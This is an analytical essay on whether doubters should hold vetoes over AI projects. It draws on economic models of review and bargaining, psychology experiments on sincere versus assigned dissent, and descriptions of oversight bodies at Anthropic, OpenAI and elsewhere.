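# Giving skeptics a veto over AI projects

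## What a veto over an AI project is, and who holds one

Organizations that want to train an AI model, release one to the public or supply one to an army usually ask somebody to review the plan. The reviewers are often people the organization employs or has chosen, who want the work to go ahead. Giving skeptics a veto would instead let people who doubt the project stop it. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares on the stock market in November 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asked who at Anthropic and OpenAI can say no when profit and safety conflict. The answer depends largely on what counts as saying no.

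A *veto* is the power to stop a project. The project can go ahead only if the holder agrees or a stated procedure, called an *override*, sets the refusal aside. On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a veto, because it can halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. A power to delay is formally weaker. A university that withholds a new model until someone has assessed the risks has not refused it, but a long enough delay has much the same effect when products become outdated within months. A holder of *advisory power* hears about the project and may object, but someone else decides. Google's external AI council of 2019 had only advisory power, and Google dissolved it after eight days, according to *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux, 2022).

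Overseers differ in their attitudes as well as their powers. Suppose a company wants to sell an army a system that picks out vehicles in drone footage. A supporter wants the sale to happen and looks for faults so that it will go well. A *skeptic* doubts that the system can distinguish a tank from a school bus, but would approve it after a convincing field trial. A *value-opposed overseer* thinks the company should not help armies find targets at all, and would vote no even after a flawless trial. Such a trial might even strengthen the objection, because the army will use a system that works. If the trial goes badly, the skeptic and the value-opposed overseer both vote no, so observers can tell them apart only when the evidence is good.

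### Capture

The main reason to look to doubters is *capture*, the process by which overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee. Pay can cause it, even without a bribe. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 account of the body that elects most of its directors, points out that corporations often pay directors in shares, which ties the directors' interests to the stockholders'. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had a similar worry about OpenAI, where many directors of the controlling foundation also sit on the commercial company's board. She found it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

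Career prospects can have the same effect, even when the overseer receives no money. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined Anthropic's Trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). He left it in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Any overseer who knows such jobs exist has a reason not to antagonize the company, though Cuéllar's move is not evidence that he was lenient as a trustee.

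A committee also relies on a model's builders for most of what it knows about the model, and it cannot object to a test result that nobody showed it. Outsiders can do little to correct what the committee is told because, as Aprill noted, companies need not publish much about how they govern themselves.

A shared outlook is harder to spot than any of these, because the overseer simply agrees, without being bought or frightened. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, spoke of "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people sincerely believe that their work is for the good of humanity. The choice of overseers can create such agreement from the start. Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that this could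 either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

### The case for skeptics, and what could go wrong

Skeptics are appealing as overseers because they do not start from the company's outlook. They are more likely to ask for a test the team did not run, and slower to accept a known flaw as tolerable. If every reviewer leans toward yes, their mistakes will tend to be *false approvals*, in which they let through a project that someone should have stopped. Skeptics lean the other way. Giving them a veto, and not only a hearing, also answers a criticism of ethics reviews in general. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that a file showing that people considered the risks can take the place of a changed decision, so a review without power leaves everyone feeling they acted responsibly but does not change the outcome. Still,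 skepticism protects against only one of the four routes to capture, which is sharing the company's outlook. A skeptic can still be captured by holding company shares, hoping for a company job, or seeing only the company's test results.

*Sabotage* is the use of an oversight post to make a project or body fail, whatever the merits of the matter under review. A saboteur can do this without refusing anything outright, by asking for another study each time the last one finds no problems. Value-opposed overseers are the most obvious suspects, though someone who rejects a project's aims can still rule honestly on whether it meets a stated standard. Someone with no objection to the technology may also sabotage a project to help a competitor. Sabotage is hard to police because, from outside, a saboteur's repeated refusals look like those of a careful skeptic who has had a run of bad projects to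 review.

*Paralysis* is the state in which reviews pile up or deadlock, and good projects wait along with bad ones. It can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Google planned four meetings a year for its 2019 council. On that schedule, a committee with a veto over every project could keep each one waiting for three months, though the schedule may suit a body with nothing to decide. Some of the delayed projects would be safety fixes. Skeptics add to the load because they ask for more evidence and are more prone to *false refusal*, which means stopping a project that should have gone ahead. A project stopped this way tends to come back for another review.

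Skeptics who hold a veto can burn out. Their job is largely to disappoint colleagues who have spent months on something, which loses them goodwill and may also hurt their careers. Sahoo and colleagues write that researchers who resist military work face career penalties and lose resources. Google expected the members of its council to serve without pay. When worn-out skeptics resign, the organization has to replace them, and the candidates who find the job bearable may be the ones who seldom disagree with the organization. Burnout can therefore bring back the capture that the skeptics were there to prevent.

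### Two proposals

Candelon and colleagues, two consultants at BCG and a professor at the business school Insead, argued for a company veto in *Fortune* magazine in March 2022. They took their design from banks. A senior executive, ideally the chief risk officer, would sign off on every AI project and chair an AI review board with the power to veto any of them. The board's members would come from inside and outside the company, including civil society, and some should be "known for their unconventional viewpoints." Before a launch, the board would audit the project, name the people responsible for each risk and approve their plans for dealing with it.

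This falls short of a skeptics' veto. The chair is one of the company's own executives, and the members with unconventional views have no stated power to stop anything by themselves. Candelon and colleagues also want the board to announce publicly whether the company followed its recommendations, which makes sense only if the company will sometimes not follow them. They worry about paralysis and insist that the board must not impede innovation, but they also assert that a stronger board is less likely to become a bottleneck, and support this only with a line from Alexander Pope. Their most concrete example does not obviously favor a veto either. A US drugstore chain used AI to advise on where to open and close stores, and its top managers realized that the system would consistently recommend closures in neighborhoods with large minority and low-income populations. The managers stepped in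 themselves, without an outside skeptic or a veto.

Sahoo and colleagues, writing about the military use of AI research, go much further. They want the communities most exposed to it to lead the design of the veto and to hold it. These communities are people living under automated targeting, minorities under heavy surveillance and migrants subject to biometric identification. A body that governs surveillance systems would give members of surveilled communities and civil rights advocates the same decision-making power as the technical experts. The veto would cover the transfer and deployment of research, but not inquiry or publication. Only certain findings could trigger it, such as credible military integration, surveillance aimed at marginalized groups or a breach of international law. Decisions would be collective, with a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. They argue that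 none of this needs a treaty, since universities can write it into contracts and funders can make it a condition of grants.

Many of the veto-holders in this scheme would oppose a project because of their values. A person who has lived under drones may well not care that a targeting system's error rate has fallen. The narrow triggers are a sensible safeguard because they turn a general objection into a factual question, whether the work will end up in a weapon, which an appeal body can check. Sahoo and colleagues still concede a "risk of capture by hostile actors," and they do not explain how to choose representatives for a community scattered across several countries. They also cite International Atomic Energy Agency inspections as a precedent for a veto, but the analogy is loose because an inspector can report a breach but cannot stop a state from building.

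Sahoo and colleagues support the proposal with a small mathematical model whose result seems decisive. Without a veto, responsibility weakens along a chain of *n* actors, and the share that anyone can enforce is αⁿ⁻¹/*n*, where α is the chance that each actor coordinates. With six actors and α at 0.95, that share is about 13 percent. Each actor also weighs the funding it could win from military work against the prestige and the cost of restraint, and at the default settings the actors settle at a restraint of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model multiplies these two numbers by the thoroughness of the ethics review to get the share of harm prevented, so even a perfect review prevents only about 2 percent. To add a veto, Sahoo and colleagues set the enforceable share to 1 and the restraint to whatever level the veto enforces, so a perfect review with enforcement at 0.9 prevents 90 percent.

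The improvement comes from those two settings, so it is an assumption of the model, not a finding. The model has no veto-holders who block the wrong project, burn out or change sides. It also assumes that more restraint always means less harm, so no refusal can be a mistake. It does show why voluntary restraint is fragile among competitors. Sahoo and colleagues call for studies of actual veto decisions to learn whether real veto-holders would do better.

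### Who holds what power now

Few bodies hold a full veto over AI projects, and those that do can use it only on a limited class of decisions.

| Body | Power over AI projects | Who else decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Veto: can halt a model's release | The chief executive rules first; the committee must choose to step in |
| German works councils, which employees elect | Veto over workplace systems that can monitor staff | A conciliation board can override |
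| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors; advises | The board and management decide on projects |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding rulings on individual posts; advice on policy | Meta |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026 | Examine and report | The company |

Anthropic's Trust is the hardest of these to classify. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, said the Trust could block important decisions on terms the company had not disclosed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, came out four days later and describes narrower powers. The Trust has a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but carries no vote on other matters that go to stockholders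 and no claim on profits. The seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, which normally lets them choose the remaining three directors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, under the terms of the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

If the trustees thought a new model too dangerous to release, they would have to learn of the plan in time to act. The Trust receives advance notice of some actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter before the share sale, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. An ordinary product release is not obviously one of these actions. If the trustees did learn in time, they could advise the board, press the directors they had elected, or replace them.

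The Trust's power to replace directors is limited. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report, one of the Trust's four directors has a special "designated" status. If the Trust names that director, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and send the matter to a vote of the employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the committee (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

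Even with loyal directors, the Trust might not have been able to block a release in October 2026. One of its four board seats was empty, so its directors had three of the six votes, and the chief executive breaks ties under the charter that loops read. A release also might not come before the board at all. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required deferring to the board on such a question.

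The Trust has no veto over projects, and Anthropic did not design it to have one. In 2023 the company wrote that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. The trustees were meant to ensure that the leadership had reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Their influence on the leadership could matter more over several years than the power to block a single release, because a board majority can replace a chief executive. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

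The trustees are not necessarily skeptics. In October 2026 there were four: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, whose appointment Anthropic had just announced. Cuéllar's departure had left the fifth seat vacant. Anthropic explained when Fontaine joined that sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. In the first trustees, the company looked for thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits, and it did not list doubt about its own project. Mowshowitz regards the Trust as a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body, and the change in its membership supports his view. The original five included Paul Christiano,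 who founded the Alignment Research Center and works on the safety of advanced AI. None of the four trustees in October came from that field, and Christiano had by then joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

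## How a skeptic's veto changes which projects go ahead

A company that gave a skeptic a veto would stop some bad projects but also some good ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many of each come up for review and how much harm a bad one does. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) worked out the basic arithmetic in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, which compares markets with bureaucracies by modeling each as two reviewers who make mistakes. A project needs approval from both reviewers in the bureaucracy but from only one in the market, where an inventor whom one firm turns down can try the other.

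A skeptic's veto adds a second reviewer in series with the company's ordinary review, so a project needs both approvals to go ahead. If each reviewer independently approves a certain project with probability *p*, both approve it with probability *p*². If the reviewers worked in parallel, so that either one's approval was enough, the project would pass with probability *p*(2 − *p*). When *p* is 0.8, the project has a 64 percent chance of passing in series and a 96 percent chance in parallel. Reviewers in series therefore approve fewer bad projects and also fewer good ones.

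### Counting the mistakes

An invented example shows when a skeptic's veto is worth having. A company considers 100 AI projects, of which 80 are good. Its ordinary reviewer passes 90 percent of the good projects and 30 percent of the bad ones, so 72 good projects and 6 bad ones go ahead. If each good project adds 1 to the total value and each bad one subtracts *L*, the total is 72 − 6*L*. The company then gives a veto to a skeptic, who reviews the projects that passed and approves 70 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. On average, 50.4 good projects and 0.6 bad ones go ahead, for a total of 50.4 − 0.6*L*. The veto increases the total value if *L* is greater than 4.

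The break-even point is 4 because the skeptic blocks 21.6 good projects and 5.4 bad ones, or four good for each bad. Sah and Stiglitz arrive at a similar test. When two reviewers agree, the outcome is the same whether a project needs approval from both or from only one, so the choice between these rules depends on whether projects with "mixed reviews" make or lose money on average. A veto over customer-service chatbots might fail this test, since a bad chatbot may cost little more than a good one earns. A veto over targeting systems would probably pass, since a bad one could mistake a school bus for a tank.

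The company could also avoid every bad project by refusing everything, which has a value of 0. Refusing everything is better than the ordinary review alone when *L* is above 12, but better than the review with the skeptic only when *L* is above 84. Between those figures, adding the skeptic makes it worthwhile to pursue a line of work that the company should otherwise abandon, and even enthusiasts might accept that as an argument for the veto. Above 84, as when a single bad project would be a catastrophe, an average of 0.6 bad projects is still too many, and the company needs a much more accurate test before it approves anything.

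The case for a veto is stronger when more of the proposals are bad. If only 40 of the 100 projects were good, the veto would be worthwhile once *L* exceeded two-thirds. Sah and Stiglitz think unprofitable ideas typically outnumber profitable ones, though a company's staff may drop many of the worst before formal review.

These figures assume, as Sah and Stiglitz do, that the two reviewers err independently. Their errors are not independent if the skeptic reads the same test results as the ordinary reviewer and only requires a higher score. Every project the skeptic passes has then also passed the ordinary reviewer, so 56 good projects and 2 bad ones go ahead. With these numbers, the veto still breaks even when a bad project loses 4 times what a good one gains. But more than three times as many bad projects get through as with independent errors, and refusing everything becomes the better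 policy at a multiple of 28 instead of 84. The ordinary reviewer is also redundant, because the skeptic alone would make the same decisions. If the skeptic also adopts the ordinary reviewer's standard, the two approve the same 78 projects and the veto has no effect.

| Who reviews | Good approved | Bad approved | Value | Beats the ordinary reviewer alone if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviewer | 72 | 6 | 72 − 6*L* | |
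| With an independent skeptic | 50.4 | 0.6 | 50.4 − 0.6*L* | *L* > 4 |
| With a skeptic who reads the same evidence | 56 | 2 | 56 − 2*L* | *L* > 4 |
| With an independent reviewer who is no stricter | 64.8 | 1.8 | 64.8 − 1.8*L* | *L* > 1.7 |
| With someone who makes identical decisions | 72 | 6 | 72 − 6*L* | never |

An independent reviewer who runs separate tests but is no stricter than the first reviewer does better than the independent skeptic at any *L* below 12. For projects that can do moderate harm, a company may therefore gain more from a second source of evidence than from extra skepticism. The skeptic's added strictness is worthwhile only when the harm is large.

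Reviewers also adjust to one another. When Sah and Stiglitz let them choose their own standards, those in series are more lenient than those in parallel, because each knows that someone else will check. In one of their examples, when enough of the projects are bad, the best arrangement in series is for one reviewer to pass every good project and the other to block every bad one, so the lenient reviewer adds nothing. A product team that knows a skeptic will review its project might also stop looking hard for faults. If the ordinary reviewer in the invented example approved everything, the value at *L* = 10 would fall from 44.4 to 36. That is still far more than the 12 the company would get with no skeptic, but the veto would add less than intended.

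A veto's effect also depends on what happens when the skeptic does nothing. Sah and Stiglitz compare a rule under which every reviewer must approve a project with one under which it goes ahead unless somebody objects. The two rules give the same results if the reviewers can coordinate without any effort or delay, but not if the skeptic is overworked. A backlog then stalls projects that need a signature, and lets through bad projects that need only the absence of an objection. OpenAI's safety committee risks such false approvals because it must choose to step in.

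### Proposals built to pass

So far each project has been fixed, but a developer who knows about the veto can change the project to get it through. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed this kind of bargaining in local referendums on public spending. In their model, an official who wants the largest possible budget proposes one figure to the voters. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level the official does not control. The official knows exactly what the voters want, and there is only one vote. Voters will accept any budget they consider at least as good as the fallback, so the official proposes the largest budget that meets that condition.

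An AI project can fall anywhere on a line from 0, meaning no project, to 1, meaning everything the developer wants, such as releasing a model to the whole public with every feature switched on. The overseer has an ideal point on this line and dislikes departures from it equally in both directions. An overseer whose ideal is 0.3 finds a project at 0.6 as bad as no project, because both are 0.3 away, and will accept anything up to 0.6, so the developer proposes 0.6. An overseer whose ideal is 0.1 accepts up to 0.2, and one whose ideal is 0 or below accepts nothing. If the overseer's ideal is 0.5 or higher, the developer gets the whole project and the veto has no effect.

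In this model, the veto cuts the project from 1 to 0.6 even though the overseer at 0.3 never refuses anything, so counting refusals would understate the veto's effect. The overseer is still no better off with a project at 0.6 than with no project at all, because the developer makes the offer and can take the whole benefit of the bargain.

If a good field trial moves a skeptic's ideal from 0.1 to 0.3, the largest project the skeptic will accept grows from 0.2 to 0.6, so the developer has a strong reason to run the trial. A value-opposed overseer's ideal stays at 0 whatever the trial shows, so the developer can only give up or look for a way around the veto.

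Romer and Rosenthal also rule out bluffing by assuming that the official knows what voters want. Suppose an overseer who prefers 0.3 persuades the developer that they prefer 0.15. The developer, expecting a veto of anything above 0.3, proposes 0.3, which is what the overseer wanted. A veto holder can therefore gain by seeming more hostile than they are. If developers learn to doubt apparent hostility, they will sometimes propose too much to an overseer who really is hostile. The overseer will then veto the project, even though both sides would have preferred a smaller one to none.

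The fallback matters as much as the overseer's ideal. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge is in worse condition. They also cite Oregon, where the amount a school district could levy without a vote depended on its tax base in 1916. They predicted that districts with a small 1916 base, and so a poor fallback, would spend more, other things being equal. They were preparing to test this when they published.

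An AI developer can use the same leverage. If a refusal would leave an old, faulty system running, and the overseer at 0.3 considers that as bad as a project at 0.8, the developer can get the 0.8 project approved. A warning that a careless rival will fill the gap has the same effect if the overseer believes it. The overseer's best defense is to make the result of refusing less bad, for instance by insisting that the company keep the old system in good repair. Requiring a pilot can also help. If a pilot at 0.2 is already running and would continue after a refusal, the overseer at 0.3 will accept no more than 0.4.

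### Effort and candor

Romer and Rosenthal's voters do not have to find anything out, but reviewers of AI systems do, and the work is tedious. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) asks whether someone who disagrees with the decision maker will do more of this work. In the model, a decision maker must choose an action that fits facts nobody yet knows. An adviser also wants the action to fit the facts but starts with a different guess about them, and both know they disagree. The adviser is more likely to find evidence by working harder, but would rather avoid the effort. The adviser can hide the evidence but cannot falsify it, and the decision maker cannot pay the adviser according to effort or results.

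An adviser who disagrees with the decision maker puts more effort into finding evidence because the adviser expects it to move the decision maker toward the adviser's view. Suppose that both would see any evidence found, that it would move each of them halfway from their initial guess toward what it indicates, and that each has a loss equal to the square of the gap between the action and the truth. If their initial beliefs have a variance of 1, evidence is worth 0.5 to an adviser who agrees with the decision maker, only because it reduces uncertainty. An adviser whose guess differs by 1 also expects the evidence to cut the disagreement to 0.5, which reduces the loss from disagreement from 1 to 0.25, so the evidence is worth 1.25 to that adviser. In general, disagreement adds μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ² to the value of evidence, where μ is the size of the disagreement and ρ is the weight that both give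 to the evidence.

If only the skeptic sees the evidence, the skeptic may withhold moderately good news about a project, because it would lead the board to approve more than the skeptic thinks wise. Overwhelmingly good news would convince the skeptic too, so the skeptic reports it. The board knows this and takes silence as a sign that the skeptic is withholding good news. That suspicion gives the skeptic another reason to look for evidence, since a skeptic with no findings to show loses influence.

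Che and Kartik find that a like-minded adviser is best when the adviser's effort is fixed. When effort can vary, the decision maker does better with an adviser who disagrees at least slightly, because slight disagreement raises effort while causing almost no concealment. They do not show that more disagreement is always better, so a board following their result would look for a mild skeptic before a strong one.

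Their model also distinguishes a skeptic from an overseer with opposed values. Someone who shares the board's beliefs but wants a different outcome does not expect evidence to change the board's mind in their favor. When everyone can see the evidence, such a person has no more reason to look for it than a like-minded adviser does. When the adviser can hide evidence, one with opposed values searches somewhat harder, but concealment offsets the benefit. In one numerical example, an adviser with slightly different preferences is worse for the decision maker than a like-minded one, and only a large difference makes the adviser worth having. The adviser who works hardest differs from the board in both beliefs and preferences, such as an opponent of military AI who is also convinced that honest tests will show the targeting system to be unreliable.

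These results concern advisers, and a veto changes the incentives. Che and Kartik compare a decision maker who keeps the decision with one who hands it over entirely to the adviser. An adviser who takes over can make full use of any findings, which encourages investigation, but can also act on their own opinion without any findings, which discourages it more. In the numerical case above, the value of evidence to the adviser falls from 1.25 back to 0.5, so a skeptic in charge has no more reason to investigate than someone who already agreed with the board. The original decision maker, who must now persuade the adviser, works harder.

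A veto lies between advice and full control, a case Che and Kartik leave to future work. A skeptic who can refuse projects but not launch them would probably have less reason to look for evidence, because refusing requires no findings. The developer would have more reason to produce it. This may suit AI projects fairly well, since the developer has the model, the computers and the test results. But the developer will be tempted to hide bad news, as the skeptic was tempted to hide good news, so a sensible veto holder would treat a missing test as a failed one.

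Che and Kartik conclude that the decision maker should hire someone who disagrees and keep the power to decide. But they assume a decision maker who wants the right answer and revises every belief as the evidence requires, which captured managers would not do. Whether a company needs a veto or only a good critic therefore depends largely on how captured the people who would hear the criticism are.

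*The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast, 2007) gives a reason to prefer reviewers who dislike the people they review. In the paper's model, an official must decide whether a client should get some treatment, such as a benefit or a tax investigation. The official's superior wants accurate decisions but cannot observe how hard the official works, and officials differ in how much they care about the client. A patient considering heart surgery wants an accurate diagnosis, so an official who cares about patients will work to provide one. But a tax cheat wants an inaccurate investigation, so an official who dislikes tax cheats will work harder than one who sympathizes with them.

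Complaints shift the balance further because a developer who wants approval whether or not the system is safe will appeal against a false refusal but say nothing about a false approval. Such a developer therefore benefits from a careless reviewer. In a 2004 draft, Prendergast gives the example of a shop assistant who makes random errors in giving change. Customers protest when they receive too little but can keep quiet when they receive too much, so they benefit from the assistant's carelessness.

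Prendergast's model supports hostile investigators better than hostile veto holders. In the model, the superior can see the official's information and can investigate and reverse a decision, and the official never recommends anything the information does not support. A hostile official can therefore be diligent without being able to cheat. If the superior could not see the official's evidence and override the decision, the same hostility could lead to sabotage.

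Disagreement reduces candor, and payment might restore some of it. In *What's the damage?*, Voss and Lingens model a government that relies on a regulator with political motives. They find that the best contract rewards a strongly environmentalist regulator for truthfully reporting that an activity does little damage. An AI skeptic could earn a similar reward for reporting that a feared risk turned out to be small. The money should not come from the developer, though, because it would then be hard to distinguish from a bribe.

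Skeptics can also restrain a project by working on it. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a manager who knows the facts and chooses a project, and a worker who may not know them and has to carry it out. Both have personal favorites among the projects. If the worker's tastes differ from the manager's, the manager has to rely more on objective information, which makes the choice more credible to the worker. The drawback is that the worker puts less effort into projects they dislike. Such dissent can be best for the organization when information is useful and uncertainty is high, which fairly describes work on new AI models. The worker in this model has no veto, and an engineering team without one can likewise influence the choice if it will not work hard on a project it considers reckless.

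### Who gets the post

Giving a reviewer a veto changes who gets the job. A company that must accept a reviewer's refusals will look for someone who seldom refuses. Asking whether a given skeptic would do more good with a veto is therefore misleading, because the company may really be choosing between an agreeable reviewer with a veto and a sharp critic without one. The critic can find faults that the agreeable reviewer would miss, and managers may act on them.

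Che and Kartik's model supports this objection even for an honest company, since nobody in the model is corrupt. A decision maker who keeps control does best to choose an adviser who disagrees at least a little, but one who is going to hand over the decision does best to choose someone like-minded, because disagreement does more harm when the person who disagrees has the final say.

In the invented example, suppose a critic objects to the same 5.4 bad projects and 21.6 good ones as the independent skeptic but has no veto. In response, managers drop half of these bad projects and mistakenly drop a fifth of the good ones. The value is then about 67.7 − 3.3*L*. When *L* is above 1.6, this is better than having a tame veto holder, who approves whatever the ordinary reviewer approves. When *L* is below 6.4, it is also better than giving the skeptic a veto, because managers who can tell a strong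 objection from a weak one let many good projects go ahead.

Some evidence from ordinary companies also fits the idea that colleagues can restrain a leader without a veto. *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) counts top executives as independent if they joined the firm before the current chief executive was appointed. These executives work under the chief executive and have no formal power to overrule anyone. Firms with a smaller share of them tended to be less profitable and to have more managerial slack. This does not prove that independence caused the better results, because troubled firms may lose long-serving executives for other reasons.

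The best reply to this objection is that the company need not appoint the skeptic. Landier and colleagues' independent executives are those the current chief executive did not bring in. Employees elect German works councils, and the communities in Sahoo and colleagues' proposal would hold the veto themselves. A body whose members the company does not choose can have a veto without giving the company a reason or an opportunity to pick someone compliant. An experiment in India tested a related change in who assigns and pays a company's auditors.

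The reply is strongest when a bad project would cause a large loss. At *L* = 50, the skeptic with a veto produces a value of about 20, while the critic without one produces a loss of about 97. For the critic to match the skeptic, managers would have to act on roughly 94 percent of the critic's valid objections instead of half. Managers who stand to make a lot of money from a release are unlikely to act on that many, and they can also stop inviting the critic to meetings.

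Outside appointment has its own problems. Prendergast finds that when applicants differ enough in their views and the employer cannot easily see those views, a job tends to attract the people the employer most wants and those it least wants, while people in the middle stay away. A post that checks AI developers could therefore attract both determined critics and admirers of the industry. Giving one outside authority control of all the appointments is also risky. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, find that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralized, partly because a very capable person at the top has a large effect on later choices. Dividing the appointments among several bodies would probably keep quality steadier.

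A company can also have one party criticize a project and another hold the veto. An expert critic would look for faults and argue against the project before a body that the company did not choose, and only that body could stop the project. Because the critic would still have to persuade someone, they would keep the motive to investigate that Che and Kartik describe. The body's members would need to know enough to judge the critic's arguments but would not have to find every fault themselves. The body should hire the critic, because the company would still prefer a less capable one.

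## Experiments on sincere and assigned dissent

A company that wants criticism of its AI projects can ask a loyal employee to argue against each one for an afternoon. This costs less than hiring a skeptic and seems less likely to start a quarrel, but whether it works depends on why disagreement helps a group. *Sincere dissent*, which psychologists usually call authentic dissent, is disagreement by someone who holds the view. *Assigned dissent* is disagreement by someone told to argue the other side, such as a devil's advocate. If groups think better because they hear opposing arguments, the two should work equally well. If the dissenter has to believe the arguments, assigning the role to an enthusiast won't give the company the benefits of a skeptic.

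### Identical arguments, different effects

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, began testing this with three graduate students in 1998. As she recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth knew from a pretest that people would favor a low award, and every participant started below $150,000.

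Each participant then read fake messages attributed to the others in the group. Two of the others agreed with the participant. In some groups the remaining person agreed too, and in others that person argued for a high award. Participants who read the dissent all saw the same arguments, but some believed these were the person's real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

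Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more in defense of their original position, which psychologists call bolstering. They had thought up answers to an objection that nobody in the room seemed to hold, and this may have convinced them that they were right. An AI team that stages a debate before a release could likewise become more confident in the model without learning anything new about it. But Nemeth compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, so the comparison does not establish that having a devil's advocate is worse than having no dissenter.

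The participants in that experiment did not know what the devil's advocate really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether knowing would help. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the dissenting comments from a script. Some groups had a sincere dissenter. The others had a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, known to match the majority's, or known to match the position they had to argue. Participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could.

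Only sincere dissent produced more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ significantly from one another. So dissent lost its benefit because the experimenter had asked for it, even when the dissenter believed the objections and the others knew that. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat someone in a role differently, partly because they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

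This is a problem for anyone who wants to create an official post for an AI skeptic. Even if the skeptic's doubts are real, colleagues may dismiss the objections because objecting is that person's job. They would probably take the objections more seriously if the skeptic had approved several projects, since they would have seen that good evidence can persuade the skeptic. It may also help to ask the skeptic to judge projects rather than oppose them. Nemeth's experiments cannot show whether either measure works, because her dissenters had no such record or task.

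The scripts also hid some weaknesses of assigned dissent, because Nemeth gave every dissenter the same good lines. An ordinary devil's advocate could do worse. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams* points out that an advocate who does not believe the case has little to gain by pressing it hard, and research cited in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) suggests that such an advocate may produce only superficial arguments. On the other hand, an employee who plays the skeptic for long enough may become one. In the two studies in *Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001), people who argued for a view they did not hold persuaded themselves more when it was a minority view than when it was the majority's.

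### Finding the right answer

Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, but a company deciding whether to release a model cares more about whether dissent leads to the correct decision. A personal injury award has no correct answer. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) used a problem that had one. Students in groups of three acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four pilots. The analysis covered 135 groups.

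Each pilot had ten attributes. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each member saw only six of a candidate's ten attributes. For the best candidate, each member saw all three bad points and only three of the good ones. For each weaker candidate, each member saw all four good points and only two of the bad ones, and those two differed from member to member. The weaker candidates therefore looked better to every member, and the group could find the best pilot only by pooling what its members knew. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. The decision to release an AI model can have the same structure if the security engineers know of one flaw and the support staff know of another, and neither flaw looks serious alone.

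The experimenters asked each student privately for a first choice and used the answers to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed, so all the dissent was sincere.

| Members' first choices | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All the same and wrong | 28 | 7% |
| Different, and all wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Different, and one of them right | 42 | 62% |
| No hidden profile: everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |

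The 26 percent is the most surprising figure because nobody in those groups favored the right candidate at first. Disagreement made them talk longer and bring up more of what they knew, including facts about a pilot none of them had wanted. Groups with any disagreement discussed the choice for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 percent of the information, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for groups that agreed from the start. One of the groups that agreed exchanged no information and picked the candidate everyone already liked.

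A mistaken skeptic can therefore be useful, provided the group remains free to reject the mistake. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The gap between 7 and 26 percent is only just statistically significant, and one more success among the 28 groups that agreed would have raised the *p*-value from 0.04 to about 0.11. The evidence that it helps to have a member who is right is much stronger, but 38 percent of the groups with such a member still chose the wrong pilot.

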